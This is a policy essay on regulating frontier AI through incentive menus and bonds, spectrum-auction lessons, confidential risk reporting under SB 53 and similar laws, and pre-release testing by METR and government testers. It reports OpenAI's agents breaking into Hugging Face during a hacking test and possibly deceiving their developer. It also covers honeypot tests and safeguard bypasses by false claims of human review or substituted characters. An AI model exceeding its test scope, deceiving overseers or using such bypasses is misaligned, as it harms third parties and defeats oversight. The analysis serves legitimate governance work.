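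Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole extended the idea to firms that can also choose how hard to work at cutting costs. A producer picks the right contract from their menu "purely out of self-interest", according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on Tirole's 2014 award. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, has used a menu for electricity networks' investment, according to Oxera's *In praise of the economics of regulation* (2018). Such menus are designed so that a company with good opportunities to save money accepts a fairly fixed price and keeps most of the savings, while a company without them prefers a price that follows its actual costs.

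To design these menus in Baron and Myerson's model, the regulator has to know how likely each possible cost is, although Guo and Shmaya (2025) look for a policy that works fairly well without that knowledge. The regulator also needs money for subsidies, which many regulators lack. A safety agency is unlikely to pay labs to be honest, but it could vary their fees, deposits or waiting times.

### The bidders' economists write the auction rules

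The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) turned to auctions after other methods had failed. It used to award licences through hearings that took years. In 1982 Congress replaced the hearings with lotteries, and people hoping for a windfall filed nearly 400,000 applications for cellular licences. In August 1993 Congress authorised auctions and gave the agency a year to begin.

Neither the FCC nor the phone companies had experience with auctions, so both hired academics. The FCC hired John McMillan. Paul Milgrom, who had earlier analysed the persuasion game, and Robert Wilson worked for Pacific Bell, according to the Stanford University News Service. Preston McAfee, who also worked for a bidder, independently arrived at a similar design.

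They proposed to sell all the licences at once over many rounds. In each round companies could raise the bid on any licence, and the sale ended only when nobody wanted to bid again. This helped companies that needed several licences together. Suppose two licences are worth $1 million each to a company but $3 million together. If the government sold them one after the other, the company would have to bid on the first without knowing the price of the second. In a simultaneous sale it could watch both prices and switch to other licences if the pair became too expensive.

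The weakness was that every company would want to wait and see what the others bid, so Milgrom and Wilson proposed an activity rule. For example, a company that hoped to win 12 licences might have to be the leading bidder, or make a new bid, on at least six of them in every round. The FCC adopted the design and held its first auction in July 1994. Other countries copied it, and Milgrom and Wilson won the 2020 Nobel prize in economics partly for such work (Brock 2020, *Sophisticated Economics for Complex Regulatory Reform*).

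Participants describe this as a success for economics. *Selling Spectrum Rights* (McMillan, 1994) calls the design "a case study in the application of economic theory". McAfee and colleagues add that the academics kept the debate on the public interest and were generally unwilling to defend a client's goals when they conflicted with it. They also credit the FCC's chairman, Reed Hundt, with helping to prevent regulatory capture.

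Nik-Khah (2008), in *A tale of two auctions*, went through the FCC's archives and reached a less flattering conclusion. He argues that commercial funding determined how much the game theorists took part and what kind of work they did, and that their own accounts leave this out. On his reading, the companies' interests helped shape a design that the economists later presented as the product of theory.

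The insiders' own account partly supports him. MCI, the only major phone company without spectrum, wanted a single national licence, while companies that already covered part of the country wanted to buy the rest piece by piece. Most of the economists at first preferred to sell licences one after another, but they couldn't agree on the order because every order favoured somebody. That disagreement helped the simultaneous design win.

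But a design that companies with opposed interests can all accept is not necessarily bad for the public. The FCC also capped how much spectrum one company could hold in an area, which guaranteed at least three new competitors in every market. Existing operators had little reason to ask for that. The choice to sell many small licences in 1995–96 looks worse in hindsight. *Measuring the Efficiency of an FCC Spectrum Auction* (Fox and Bajari, 2013) estimates that four large regional licences would have been an improvement. Neither finding shows who influenced whom. The archives can show who paid for an argument, but the FCC might have accepted the same argument from someone no company was paying.

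When the FCC was designing its auctions, anyone with the right training could test an argument about the rules with algebra or a laboratory experiment, without knowing any company's secrets, and rival bidders were paying people to look for flaws. Drafters of AI rules mostly lack this advantage, because a rival lab can't test a claim in the same way when it is about a model the lab has never seen.

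### What bidders did with the rules

Bidders soon began using their bids to warn rivals off, which the auction's designers had not intended. Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, studied a sale of 1,479 licences between August 1996 and January 1997, in which 153 companies registered to bid. US West and a smaller company, McLeod, were competing for Rochester, Minnesota, which the FCC had numbered market 378. In round 59 US West bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had been the leading bidder since round 24. US West used the last three digits to signal that it was retaliating for McLeod's bids on Rochester. McLeod had to pay $58,000 more to win Waterloo back, but bid again for Rochester in round 62. US West then bid $62,378 for another of McLeod's markets, and McLeod gave up Rochester.

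The auctions made companies back their claims with money, but changing the last three digits of a bid cost almost nothing, so companies could use those digits to send messages to one another.

The cost to the government is hard to estimate. Cramton and Schwartz found 37 episodes of code bids or retaliation. Bidders paid only $12 million to $18 million less than the paper predicted for the licences they won this way, in a sale that raised over $2 billion. But a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out, so signalling may have lowered prices on other licences. Six companies signalled regularly and won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by population covered. On two of the three spectrum blocks, they paid about $2.50 per person covered, while other bidders paid $4.34.

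Part of that gap is due to Sprint, which didn't signal and paid unusually high prices. Without it, the average for bidders that didn't signal falls to $3.58. A gap remained after Cramton and Schwartz adjusted for Sprint and for differences between markets, though the companies that signalled may also have been better at finding bargains. The FCC later made bidders choose from a list of fixed increments, which removed the spare digits. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) examines the FCC's further attempts to discourage signalling. A company can still retaliate without a code if its rival can guess the reason.

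*How (Not) to Run Auctions* (Klemperer, 2001) compares European governments' sales of third-generation (3G) mobile phone licences in 2000, which showed that the same rules can work well in one country and badly in another. Britain had four existing operators and offered five licences, with a limit of one per company. At least one newcomer was certain to win, so nine newcomers entered, and the sale raised €39 billion, or about €650 per person. The Netherlands used essentially the same design but had five existing operators for its five licences. The strongest potential newcomers formed partnerships with the existing operators instead of bidding against them. The one newcomer that did bid, Versatel, stopped after a rival threatened to sue it for damages if it continued. The Dutch government had forecast almost €10 billion and got less than €3 billion.

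Klemperer was the British government's principal auction theorist, so he had reason to stress auction design. But investors' declining enthusiasm for 3G during 2000 cannot account for much of the Dutch shortfall, because Germany held its auction just after the Dutch one and still raised over €600 per person (Klemperer 2002). An ascending auction reveals what a licence is worth only if another bidder is willing to push the price up.

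The theory was strongest in the FCC's "incentive auction" of 2016–17, which bought spectrum back from television stations and sold it to mobile carriers. The FCC offered stations a falling price to give up their licences, and a station could leave whenever the price became too low. As in the Vickrey auction, an owner with one station did best by staying in until the price reached the station's true value, but many owners had several stations.

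A simplified example shows why that matters. A town has four stations, worth $10 million, $20 million, $30 million and $60 million to their owners, and the FCC needs to buy any two. If each has a separate owner, the price falls until only two stations remain, at $30 million each, and the FCC pays $60 million in total. Suppose instead that one company owns the two cheapest stations. It would gain $30 million by selling both. If it keeps the $20 million station out of the auction, the price stops at $60 million, so the company gains $50 million on its other station and the FCC pays $120 million in total. The owner of the $30 million station also benefits, because it is paid $60 million too.

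Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues (2025), in *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction*, simulated the auction to measure this effect. Withholding stations raised payments by 13.5% for the amount of spectrum the FCC eventually bought, and by 42.4% for the larger amount it first sought. These figures compare two simulations and don't measure what owners did, but the behaviour of three private equity firms is also consistent with withholding. They bought 48 stations before the auction, gave up 19 in it and sold another 26 soon afterwards, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Ownership concentration and strategic supply reduction*. They generally made money on the 19 and lost money on the 26, as one would expect if they had held stations back to raise the price.

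Doraszelski and colleagues still consider the auction a triumph of market design. They estimate that the FCC could have avoided 71% to 89% of the extra cost by barring owners from holding back the stations it needed less while selling the ones it needed more, if that rule had survived a legal challenge. The proof that bidders do best by bidding honestly was correct, but it assumed that each bidder owned only one station.

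### A bond or a review

An auction would be a poor way to decide which lab may release a model first. Suppose going first is worth $80 million to one lab, whose model would do an expected $100 million of harm to other people, and $60 million to a second lab, whose model would do $1 million of harm. In a second-price auction, each lab would bid what going first is worth to it, and the first lab would win. Society would lose $20 million, when it could have gained $59 million, because the bids would not reflect the harm to everyone else. Klemperer made a similar objection to the German 3G auction, which let bidding determine how many operators the country would have, so that the outcome depended on the bidders' profits rather than their customers' welfare.

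To learn about danger, a regulator has to offer an option whose price depends on harm. Here is a made-up menu for a lab with a new model:

- **Review.** The lab waits while the government examines the model, which costs the lab $5 million in delay and staff time.
- **Bond.** The lab releases the model at once but first deposits $100 million, which it forfeits if the model causes serious harm.

A lab that knows its risk of serious harm is 1% expects to lose $1 million under the bond, so it chooses the bond. A lab that knows its risk is 10% expects to lose $10 million under the bond, so it chooses the review. Neither has to tell the regulator anything. The $4 million the safer lab saves by avoiding the review is its information rent.

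The size of the bond matters. For a bond of B million dollars, the two labs make different choices if

0.01 × B < 5 < 0.10 × B

which means that B must lie between 50 and 500.

| Bond ($ million) | Expected loss at 1% risk | Expected loss at 10% risk | What the labs choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.4 | 4 | Both take the bond |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | The safer lab takes the bond, the riskier one the review |
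| 600 | 6 | 60 | Both take the review |

The menu also gives a lab a reason to test its model. A lab that thinks its risk is equally likely to be 1% or 10% would expect to lose $5.5 million on the bond, so it would take the review for $5 million. If it could learn from a test which figure was right, it would take the bond at 1% and the review at 10%, at an average cost of $3 million. It would therefore pay up to $2 million for the test. A duty that begins only when a lab knows of a danger gives the lab a reason not to test.

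The lab has to hand over the money in advance. Australia once auctioned satellite television licences without requiring deposits, and bidders withdrew their highest bids. One price fell from A$212 million to A$117 million, according to McAfee in *Auction Design for the Real World*. A lab with only $40 million could likewise promise $100 million and fail to pay it in full. At a 10% risk, it would expect to lose at most $4 million, so it would choose the bond and look safe.

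Even with a deposit, separating the two labs may not protect the public. Suppose a serious harm would cost other people $100 billion and a review would always prevent it. A $5 million review is worthwhile for any model with a risk above 0.005%. But the lab with a 1% risk would skip the review to save $4 million, exposing the public to an expected loss of $1 billion. A lab prefers the review when its risk exceeds 5/B, whereas the public wants one when the risk exceeds 5/H, where B is the bond and H is the harm, both in millions of dollars. These thresholds match only if the bond equals the harm. Hardly any company could lock up $100 billion for each model, so the menu works worst for catastrophes.

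It also sorts labs by what they believe about their models, and those beliefs may be wrong. For example, three labs might have models with a true risk of 6% but estimate it at 2%, 6% and 10%. If the bond is $100 million, a lab takes it when it estimates the risk at below 5%. Only the first lab does so, and its model is released without a review because the lab underestimated the risk. Tests of AI models are still unreliable enough that even a careful lab could make a mistake of this size.

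The cost of waiting is also private information. A lab with a rival about to release a similar model might lose $50 million from a delay, so it would choose the bond whether its risk was 10% or 40%. A regulator who took that choice as a sign of safety would be mistaken, because it would reflect the lab's commercial position. A lab with several models may also behave like the owner of several television stations. It might accept a $10 million expected loss on its first model to avoid choosing a review, if that choice would mark the lab as risky and bring closer scrutiny of its next three models.

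The regulator must also be able to trace harm to the model. If it could do so only a quarter of the time, the 10% lab would expect to lose $2.5 million, so it would take the bond. The range of bonds that separates the two labs would rise to between $200 million and $2 billion.

A bond could still be useful for harms that labs can estimate and pay for and investigators can trace, such as leaks of customers' data. For a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, the calculation supports requiring a review of every lab, because an option to skip the review would appeal most to labs that are overconfident or in a hurry.

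## Confidential reporting of AI capabilities to government

A government can order a lab to report what it knows, instead of pricing options so that the lab's choice reveals its risk. Labs object, with some reason, that rivals and attackers could learn a lot from a public report, so lawmakers usually promise to keep the sensitive parts secret. The reporting duty and the promise of secrecy together make up a confidential disclosure regime. California has had one for frontier AI since January 2026.

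### From the lab to the reader

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Each report is "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their frontier models. All frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

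The incident form covers the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The statute does not specify what a quarterly summary must contain. Only staff with "a specific need to know" may read the summaries, and the public cannot obtain either kind of report under California's public records law. The office must review developers' incident reports, but the statute does not require it to review the summaries or let it demand the full assessments behind them.

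The office may forward incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but this permission does not mention summaries of internal use. The legislators who write California's next frontier AI law may therefore have no way to read those summaries, which are the state's most regular source of information about unreleased models.

If a large developer withholds a report or misleads the state, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that qualifies as large. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

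The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, copies much of California's text and closes some of these gaps. A lab needs the state's agreement to change the quarterly schedule. It must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so it can't postpone the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion. New York's officials may also pass summaries of internal use to other government bodies.

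The FRONTIER Act would create a similar national regime, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office and PRIA's outside digest of the bill, *FRONTIER Act*.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act (federal bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | In force; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Introduced in July 2026, not passed |
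| Reports on internal use | Summary every three months, or on the lab's own reasonable schedule | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Model reports describe use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models | Large developers report catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Fixed reporting windows |
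| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office | A new Under Secretary of Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Secrecy | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Confidential channel for incidents; assessment reports exempt from freedom of information requests |
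| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day |

The detailed reports in the European column come from the Code, which binds only the companies that signed it, although other developers must still show that they comply with the Act. Lawyers also disagree about how far the Act covers a model that its developer never releases, and Kwon and Casper offer one reading.

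The FRONTIER Act would give officials more information from labs and more power to act on it. When a lab publishes a redacted report, California and New York require it only to explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years. The federal bill would require the lab to give the full version to the Under Secretary. The Secretary of Commerce could then suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the lab used it only internally. But the bill would also stop states from imposing their own new incident-reporting duties, and its sponsor's summary names the California and New York laws as targets.

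All these regimes need competent people to read the reports. New York's oversight office announced its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). By mid-November the state had opened registration for developers, and the attorney general had set up a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The labs will share the office's costs, so it need not stay small even if the state budget is tight. Five labs would send it 20 quarterly summaries a year. A small staff could manage that if the summaries were short, but full technical reports might overload it in the way Wagner described.

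### What labs should report about internal models

The statutes leave open what the reports should contain, so researchers have made proposals. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a single document meant to satisfy California, New York and the EU. It calls for each lab to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its internal use of AI models is acceptably safe.

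The argument has to deal separately with a model that misbehaves on its own and with an employee who misuses or steals one. In each case the lab considers means, motive and opportunity. For a misbehaving model, evidence about means includes the share of real programming tasks in the company's own code that it can complete. Evidence about motive includes "honeypot" tests, in which the model seems to have an unwatched chance to act against its developer. Evidence about opportunity covers the model's permissions and the systems that monitor it. The guide asks for all three because an argument that relies only on a lack of means will fail as the lab's models improve.

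A lab must update its report within 14 days when an internal system is riskier than anything it has released and undermines its last safety case. The system might be riskier because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a way that makes its aims harder to check. If nothing important changes, the lab files a routine report every quarter. Since the trigger is based on a comparison with the lab's own public models, it would also cover a strong model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

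Claude Mythos Preview shows what the 14-day rule would add. Anthropic's staff had an early version on February 24, 2026, and the company announced the model 42 days later, on April 7. If quarterly deadlines fall at random, the chance of one falling in that period is 42/91, or about 46%. A government relying on quarterly reports would more likely than not have received no report on the model before the announcement. The guide would have required one by about March 10, four weeks before the announcement.

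Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, start from what a model does inside the company. They include any model that a lab uses to train or test other models or to run its core systems, even if the public can use it too. Their questions cover capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. If a lab will answer only a few, they would begin with these:

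- What worrying behaviour does the lab watch for, and how will it respond?
- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

The last question may be the most useful, because an auditor could check the answer against the lab's records. Suppose staff review 900 of 1,000 changes in one month, and 1,500 of 5,000 in a month soon after. They review more changes than before, but the share they review has dropped from 90% to 30%, a change that benchmark scores don't measure.

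The two proposals differ on small changes. Delaney and colleagues would leave them to the next quarterly report. Charnock and colleagues want labs to report each new sensitive use, even if the lab thinks its safety case still holds. That would produce more paperwork but rely less on the lab's opinion of its own safety case.

Delaney and colleagues also set a standard that could weaken over time. A lab only has to argue that its internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI systems. If a careless rival released a dangerous model, every other lab's internal use would look safer by comparison, even if no lab had improved its safeguards.

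Charnock and colleagues concede that a lab could understate its risks because outsiders can't easily check a report. They think labs have little incentive to mislead, since a written record could later count against them. This looks optimistic, because the banks that understated their risk also left written records.

### Who had to be told about the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, 2026, and five days later OpenAI said that its agents had carried it out during a test of their hacking ability. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the break-in to any state.

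California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Most of the definition requires actual harm, starting at bodily injury, and there was no sign that anyone had been hurt. The one remaining category covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Every part of that was open to dispute:

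- The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or may simply have tried every available route to the answers.
- OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking, but not an attack on a real company.
- A break-in that caused limited damage may reveal little about the chance of a catastrophe.

California read its law narrowly. The state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). New York's law was not yet in effect, and Illinois's does not start until 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026).

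If the incident had qualified under both the California and New York laws, and OpenAI had discovered it on July 16, the deadline would have been July 19 in New York and July 31 in California. A report sent on the day of OpenAI's public statement would have missed New York's deadline but met California's. California would also have learned very little from the report, because the state's form has no questions about how well OpenAI had isolated the agents, how long they ran before anyone noticed, or whether earlier incidents should have warned the company.

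Arnold and Llerena point out that the definition is circular, because officials need the details of an event to judge whether it shows increased risk, but the lab has to report it only if it does. They would require short reports on a much wider range of events, including surprising behaviour and security failures that hurt nobody, and give officials the power to investigate further. Covering more events will bring in many trivial reports. To limit the burden, Arnold and Llerena would accept a brief notice first when a full report would interfere with fixing the problem.

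The FRONTIER Act might have covered the break-in, because its sponsor's summary lists "loss of control" as an incident without requiring an injury. A month after its disclosure, OpenAI called on California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

### When it pays not to look

A duty to report what a lab knows can make ignorance more attractive to the lab, a deeper weakness that better definitions would not fix. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite explained why in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), which is about a seller who can test a product before selling it.

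In an AI version of their argument, a lab's new model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and a $1 million test would show which it is. The regulator imposes restrictions in proportion to the risk. These restrictions cost the lab nothing if the model is safe, $40 million if it is dangerous and $20 million if nobody knows.

Suppose first that reporting is voluntary. The regulator knows that the test is cheap, so it assumes that a silent lab ran the test and is hiding a bad result, and it imposes the full $40 million. A lab that tests pays $1 million for the test and has an even chance of paying another $40 million, for an average of $21 million. That is less than the $40 million for staying silent, so the lab tests and the regulator learns the result.

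Now suppose the law requires labs to report any result they have. If labs obey, the regulator can believe that a silent lab has not run the test. It can no longer assume the worst, so it imposes $20 million. Testing still costs $21 million on average, so the lab saves $1 million by not testing, and the regulator learns nothing.

| Rule | Cost if the lab doesn't test ($ million) | Average cost if it tests ($ million) |
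|---|---|---|
| No duty to report; regulator assumes the worst of silence | 40 | 21 |
| Lab must report any result, in confidence | 20 | 21 |
| Lab must report any result, and publicity over a bad one costs it another $20 million | 20 | 31 |
| Lab must test and report in confidence, or pay a $5 million fine | 25 | 21 |

This does not mean that governments should repeal their reporting laws. The first row works only if the regulator can penalize labs for not reporting, and California's Office of Emergency Services has no power to restrict an AI model. The regulator must also be sure that the lab could have run the test. Otherwise, as in Dye's model, labs with the worst results can withhold them and look the same as labs that have none.

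Steven Shavell, in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), assumed that investigating a product costs some sellers more than others, so a buyer can't tell whether a silent seller is ignorant or secretive. A seller allowed to hide bad results has an extra reason to investigate, because it can still use good ones. A duty to disclose removes that reason. Shavell thought this was often an improvement, since sellers had been spending too much on information that mainly helped them get a better price. A seller under the duty would still look for information useful to buyers, because they would pay more for a product they understood. This argument applies poorly to catastrophic AI risks, because the people a model might harm are mostly not its buyers, and customers don't pay a lab extra for discovering that its model could help a stranger build a weapon.

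Labs already run many tests because they want their products to work and need to know which safeguards to build. The duty to report is more likely to discourage additional tests that have little commercial value and a real chance of an alarming result.

SB 53 only partly deals with this. It requires a summary of "any" assessment of internal risk, so a lab that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise. The lab must also follow its published safety framework, so skipping an assessment it had promised would break the law. But the lab writes the framework, so it can comply by promising only an easy test. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures.

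The regulator could require the test as well as the report. In the example, any fine above $1 million for not testing makes testing worthwhile if the lab is sure to pay it. The regulator could instead treat an untested model as dangerous, which restores the first row of the table. California may be moving toward requiring tests, since its governor recommended mandatory independent testing in November.

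A required test must also be a good one. Suppose the lab runs a weak test that detects danger only half the time. One model in four fails, and if the regulator treats every model that passes as safe, the restrictions cost the lab an average of $10 million instead of $20 million. If the report describes the method, the regulator can work out that a third of the models that pass are dangerous and restrict every passing model accordingly, at a cost of about $13.3 million each. The average cost then returns to $20 million, and the lab gains nothing from the weaker test. The most valuable part of Delaney and colleagues' guide may therefore be a technical annex giving the prompts, tools and scoring rules behind each result. Delaney and colleagues also want labs to explain why they left out any kind of evidence on the guide's list, because a reader otherwise can't distinguish a deliberate omission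 from a gap.

Avoiding a test is one of several ways to keep regulators uninformed. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, draw on the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to describe four kinds. A firm can influence:

- **what information exists**, by deciding which research to do and how;
- **who sees it**, inside the company as well as outside;
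- **how credible it seems**, for example by casting doubt on inconvenient evidence;
- **whether the firm acknowledges it**, by avoiding or limiting any recognition of a risk.

A reporting law mainly addresses the second practice, and a testing requirement the first. Neither does much about a lab that reports a worrying result along with arguments for ignoring it. Ezell and Bucknall's options include mandatory experiments, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and limits on confidentiality. Their categories come from the history of other industries, so they are a guide to what an AI regulator should look for, not evidence of how often labs do these things.

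### What secrecy buys and what it costs

Confidential reporting gives labs less reason to avoid testing. In the example, a lab saves $11 million by avoiding the test if it expects the results to become public, but only $1 million if it reports them in confidence. Charnock and colleagues likewise worry that pressure to publish details of internal governance could discourage labs from examining themselves too closely. Because the lab still saves $1 million by not testing, confidentiality works best alongside a duty to test.

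Security is another good reason for secrecy. California's legislature exempted the reports from its public records law on the grounds that they might contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident." An account of how a lab monitors its staff would help a dishonest employee avoid detection. Delaney and colleagues add a newer concern, that a misbehaving AI system might read a published description of the controls on it. Publication could also speed up the race between labs. If one company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to automated research, the others might feel they had to follow.

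Confidential reporting prevents outsiders from checking the regulator. If California's Office of Emergency Services received an alarming summary and did nothing, voters would not find out. Rival labs employ many of the people best able to spot a weak test, but those people would never see the summary. Legislators would have to rely on the lab's own account of its reports, as investors relied on drug companies' accounts of the FDA's refusal letters. A lab could describe a model one way in its confidential summary and another way to the people drafting the next bill. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but someone would have to compare the two versions to notice a violation.

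Employees provide one check on what companies report. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they warn the attorney general or a federal authority about a serious danger. These protections apply to foundation models of any size, so an employee can report a risk that the company's summary may leave out because the model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. They do not cover going to the press.

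The risk of leaks limits how many people can read a full report. If each reader had an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 10% with ten readers and 63% with a hundred. The real risk is unknown. Readers also change jobs. One contributor to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives the labs' reports. These moves are not improper, but a reader's duty of confidence has to continue after they leave a job.

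Tiered access can restrict the most sensitive material to a few readers without hiding everything from everyone else. Delaney and colleagues recommend giving the public a summary, the regulator the full report, and a handful of officials a separate annex on insider threats. Legislators could have their own tier, such as a closed briefing for the committee that drafts AI bills. California's law has no similar arrangement for its summaries of internal use.

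Governments could also share confidential reports with each other. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange these reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The EU's AI Act allows European authorities to share information with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality agreements. Such arrangements let more governments learn about unreleased models, but a leak from one government would make labs less frank with all of them.

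Some secrets also lose their value quickly. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a lab could tell regulators immediately how an internal model relates to its public ones, and tell everyone else after a short delay. A law could similarly require whole reports to be published after, say, six months. At the recent pace, the frontier would have advanced about four times by then, so a rival would learn little from an old capability score. Descriptions of safeguards still in use or of unfixed software flaws would need to stay secret for longer.

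California has chosen a more limited form of delay. From January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report that combines information on critical safety incidents and removes the companies' names. New York's version begins in 2028. Because there are so few frontier labs, readers may still guess which company was involved. The combined figures also leave out the details that would help other developers avoid the same failure. California's report will not have to cover the quarterly summaries of internal use. If legislators want those published eventually, they should write the delay and the permitted redactions into the statute, to avoid the kind of legal objections the FDA faced when it released its refusal letters.

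## Testing by governments and independent evaluators before release

A confidential report gives officials a lab's own account of its model. An outside tester can examine the model itself and may find something the lab missed or left out. How much the tester finds depends largely on what the lab provides.

### What each level of access can reveal

At the lowest level of access, the tester uses the model much as a customer would, through a chat window or an API. This is a good way to test safeguards. In earlier work with Anthropic, US government testers found they could get past safety mechanisms by claiming that a human review had taken place or by substituting characters. Anthropic then fixed these weaknesses, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

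A tester can learn little from a refusal about what the model could have done. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 hacking tasks and completes two of the other five. It may be bad at hacking, or very good at it but restrained by strong safeguards. To find out, the tester needs a version with the safeguards removed. If that version completes 60 of the 100 tasks, anyone who steals the model or gets around its safeguards will have a powerful hacking tool. The tester also needs the version with safeguards, to measure how hard they are to defeat.

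Neither version will show how the lab uses the model internally, what went wrong in training or how the lab ran its own tests. An evaluator needs the lab's documents and access to its staff to learn these things. METR (2026), the nonprofit evaluator, used non-public material when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the report's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone.

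Even a test before release may rely mostly on the lab's own figures. METR (2026) had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, including access to its visible reasoning, the text a model writes before it answers. METR ran a few tests of its own but worked mainly from what Anthropic supplied. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's largest study of Anthropic followed in November.

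| METR's work in 2026 | What its staff worked from | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 before release (September 1) | Ten days with the model, 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire and an interview | Could review and edit it |
| Misalignment section of the risk report (October 20) | Anthropic's internal report | Could veto or redact it; redacted nothing |
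| Acceleration of AI research (November 5) | Eleven weeks of internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a lab that shares more confidential information with an evaluator will usually want to keep more of it unpublished.

### Government testers

The US government's main tester is CAISI, the Commerce Department body that OpenAI's blueprint would make responsible for evaluating frontier models. On May 5, 2026, it announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements with it and had recently renegotiated them. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. Developers had sometimes given it versions with reduced safeguards.

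That total shows how much testing the programme has done. To judge the programme, a legislator would also want to know how many assessments found a serious problem and how many led a lab to change or delay a release.

The agreements are voluntary, and SecureWorld notes that CAISI lacks permanent legal standing. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lost his job as its director after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his equity in the company to take the job. The objection is understandable, but most people who know how to test a frontier model learned at a lab. It is unclear how the agreements fit with the White House's unpublished 30-day review.

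Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work. In a written parliamentary answer on December 3 (Reed and Elmore, *USA*, 2026), the minister Chris Elmore said that the institute continued to test the world's most capable models before deployment and maintained "strong relationships" with developers, including Anthropic. If the institute depends on a developer's goodwill for access to future models, it has a reason to soften its criticism of earlier ones.

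After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked in September whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she also asked how confident ministers were in developers' testing before deployment. Government testing that began a few weeks before launch would have been too late to prevent the break-in.

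### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Their combined work equaled that of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave the team workspace and company equipment. The team saw benchmark scores for internal models, data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

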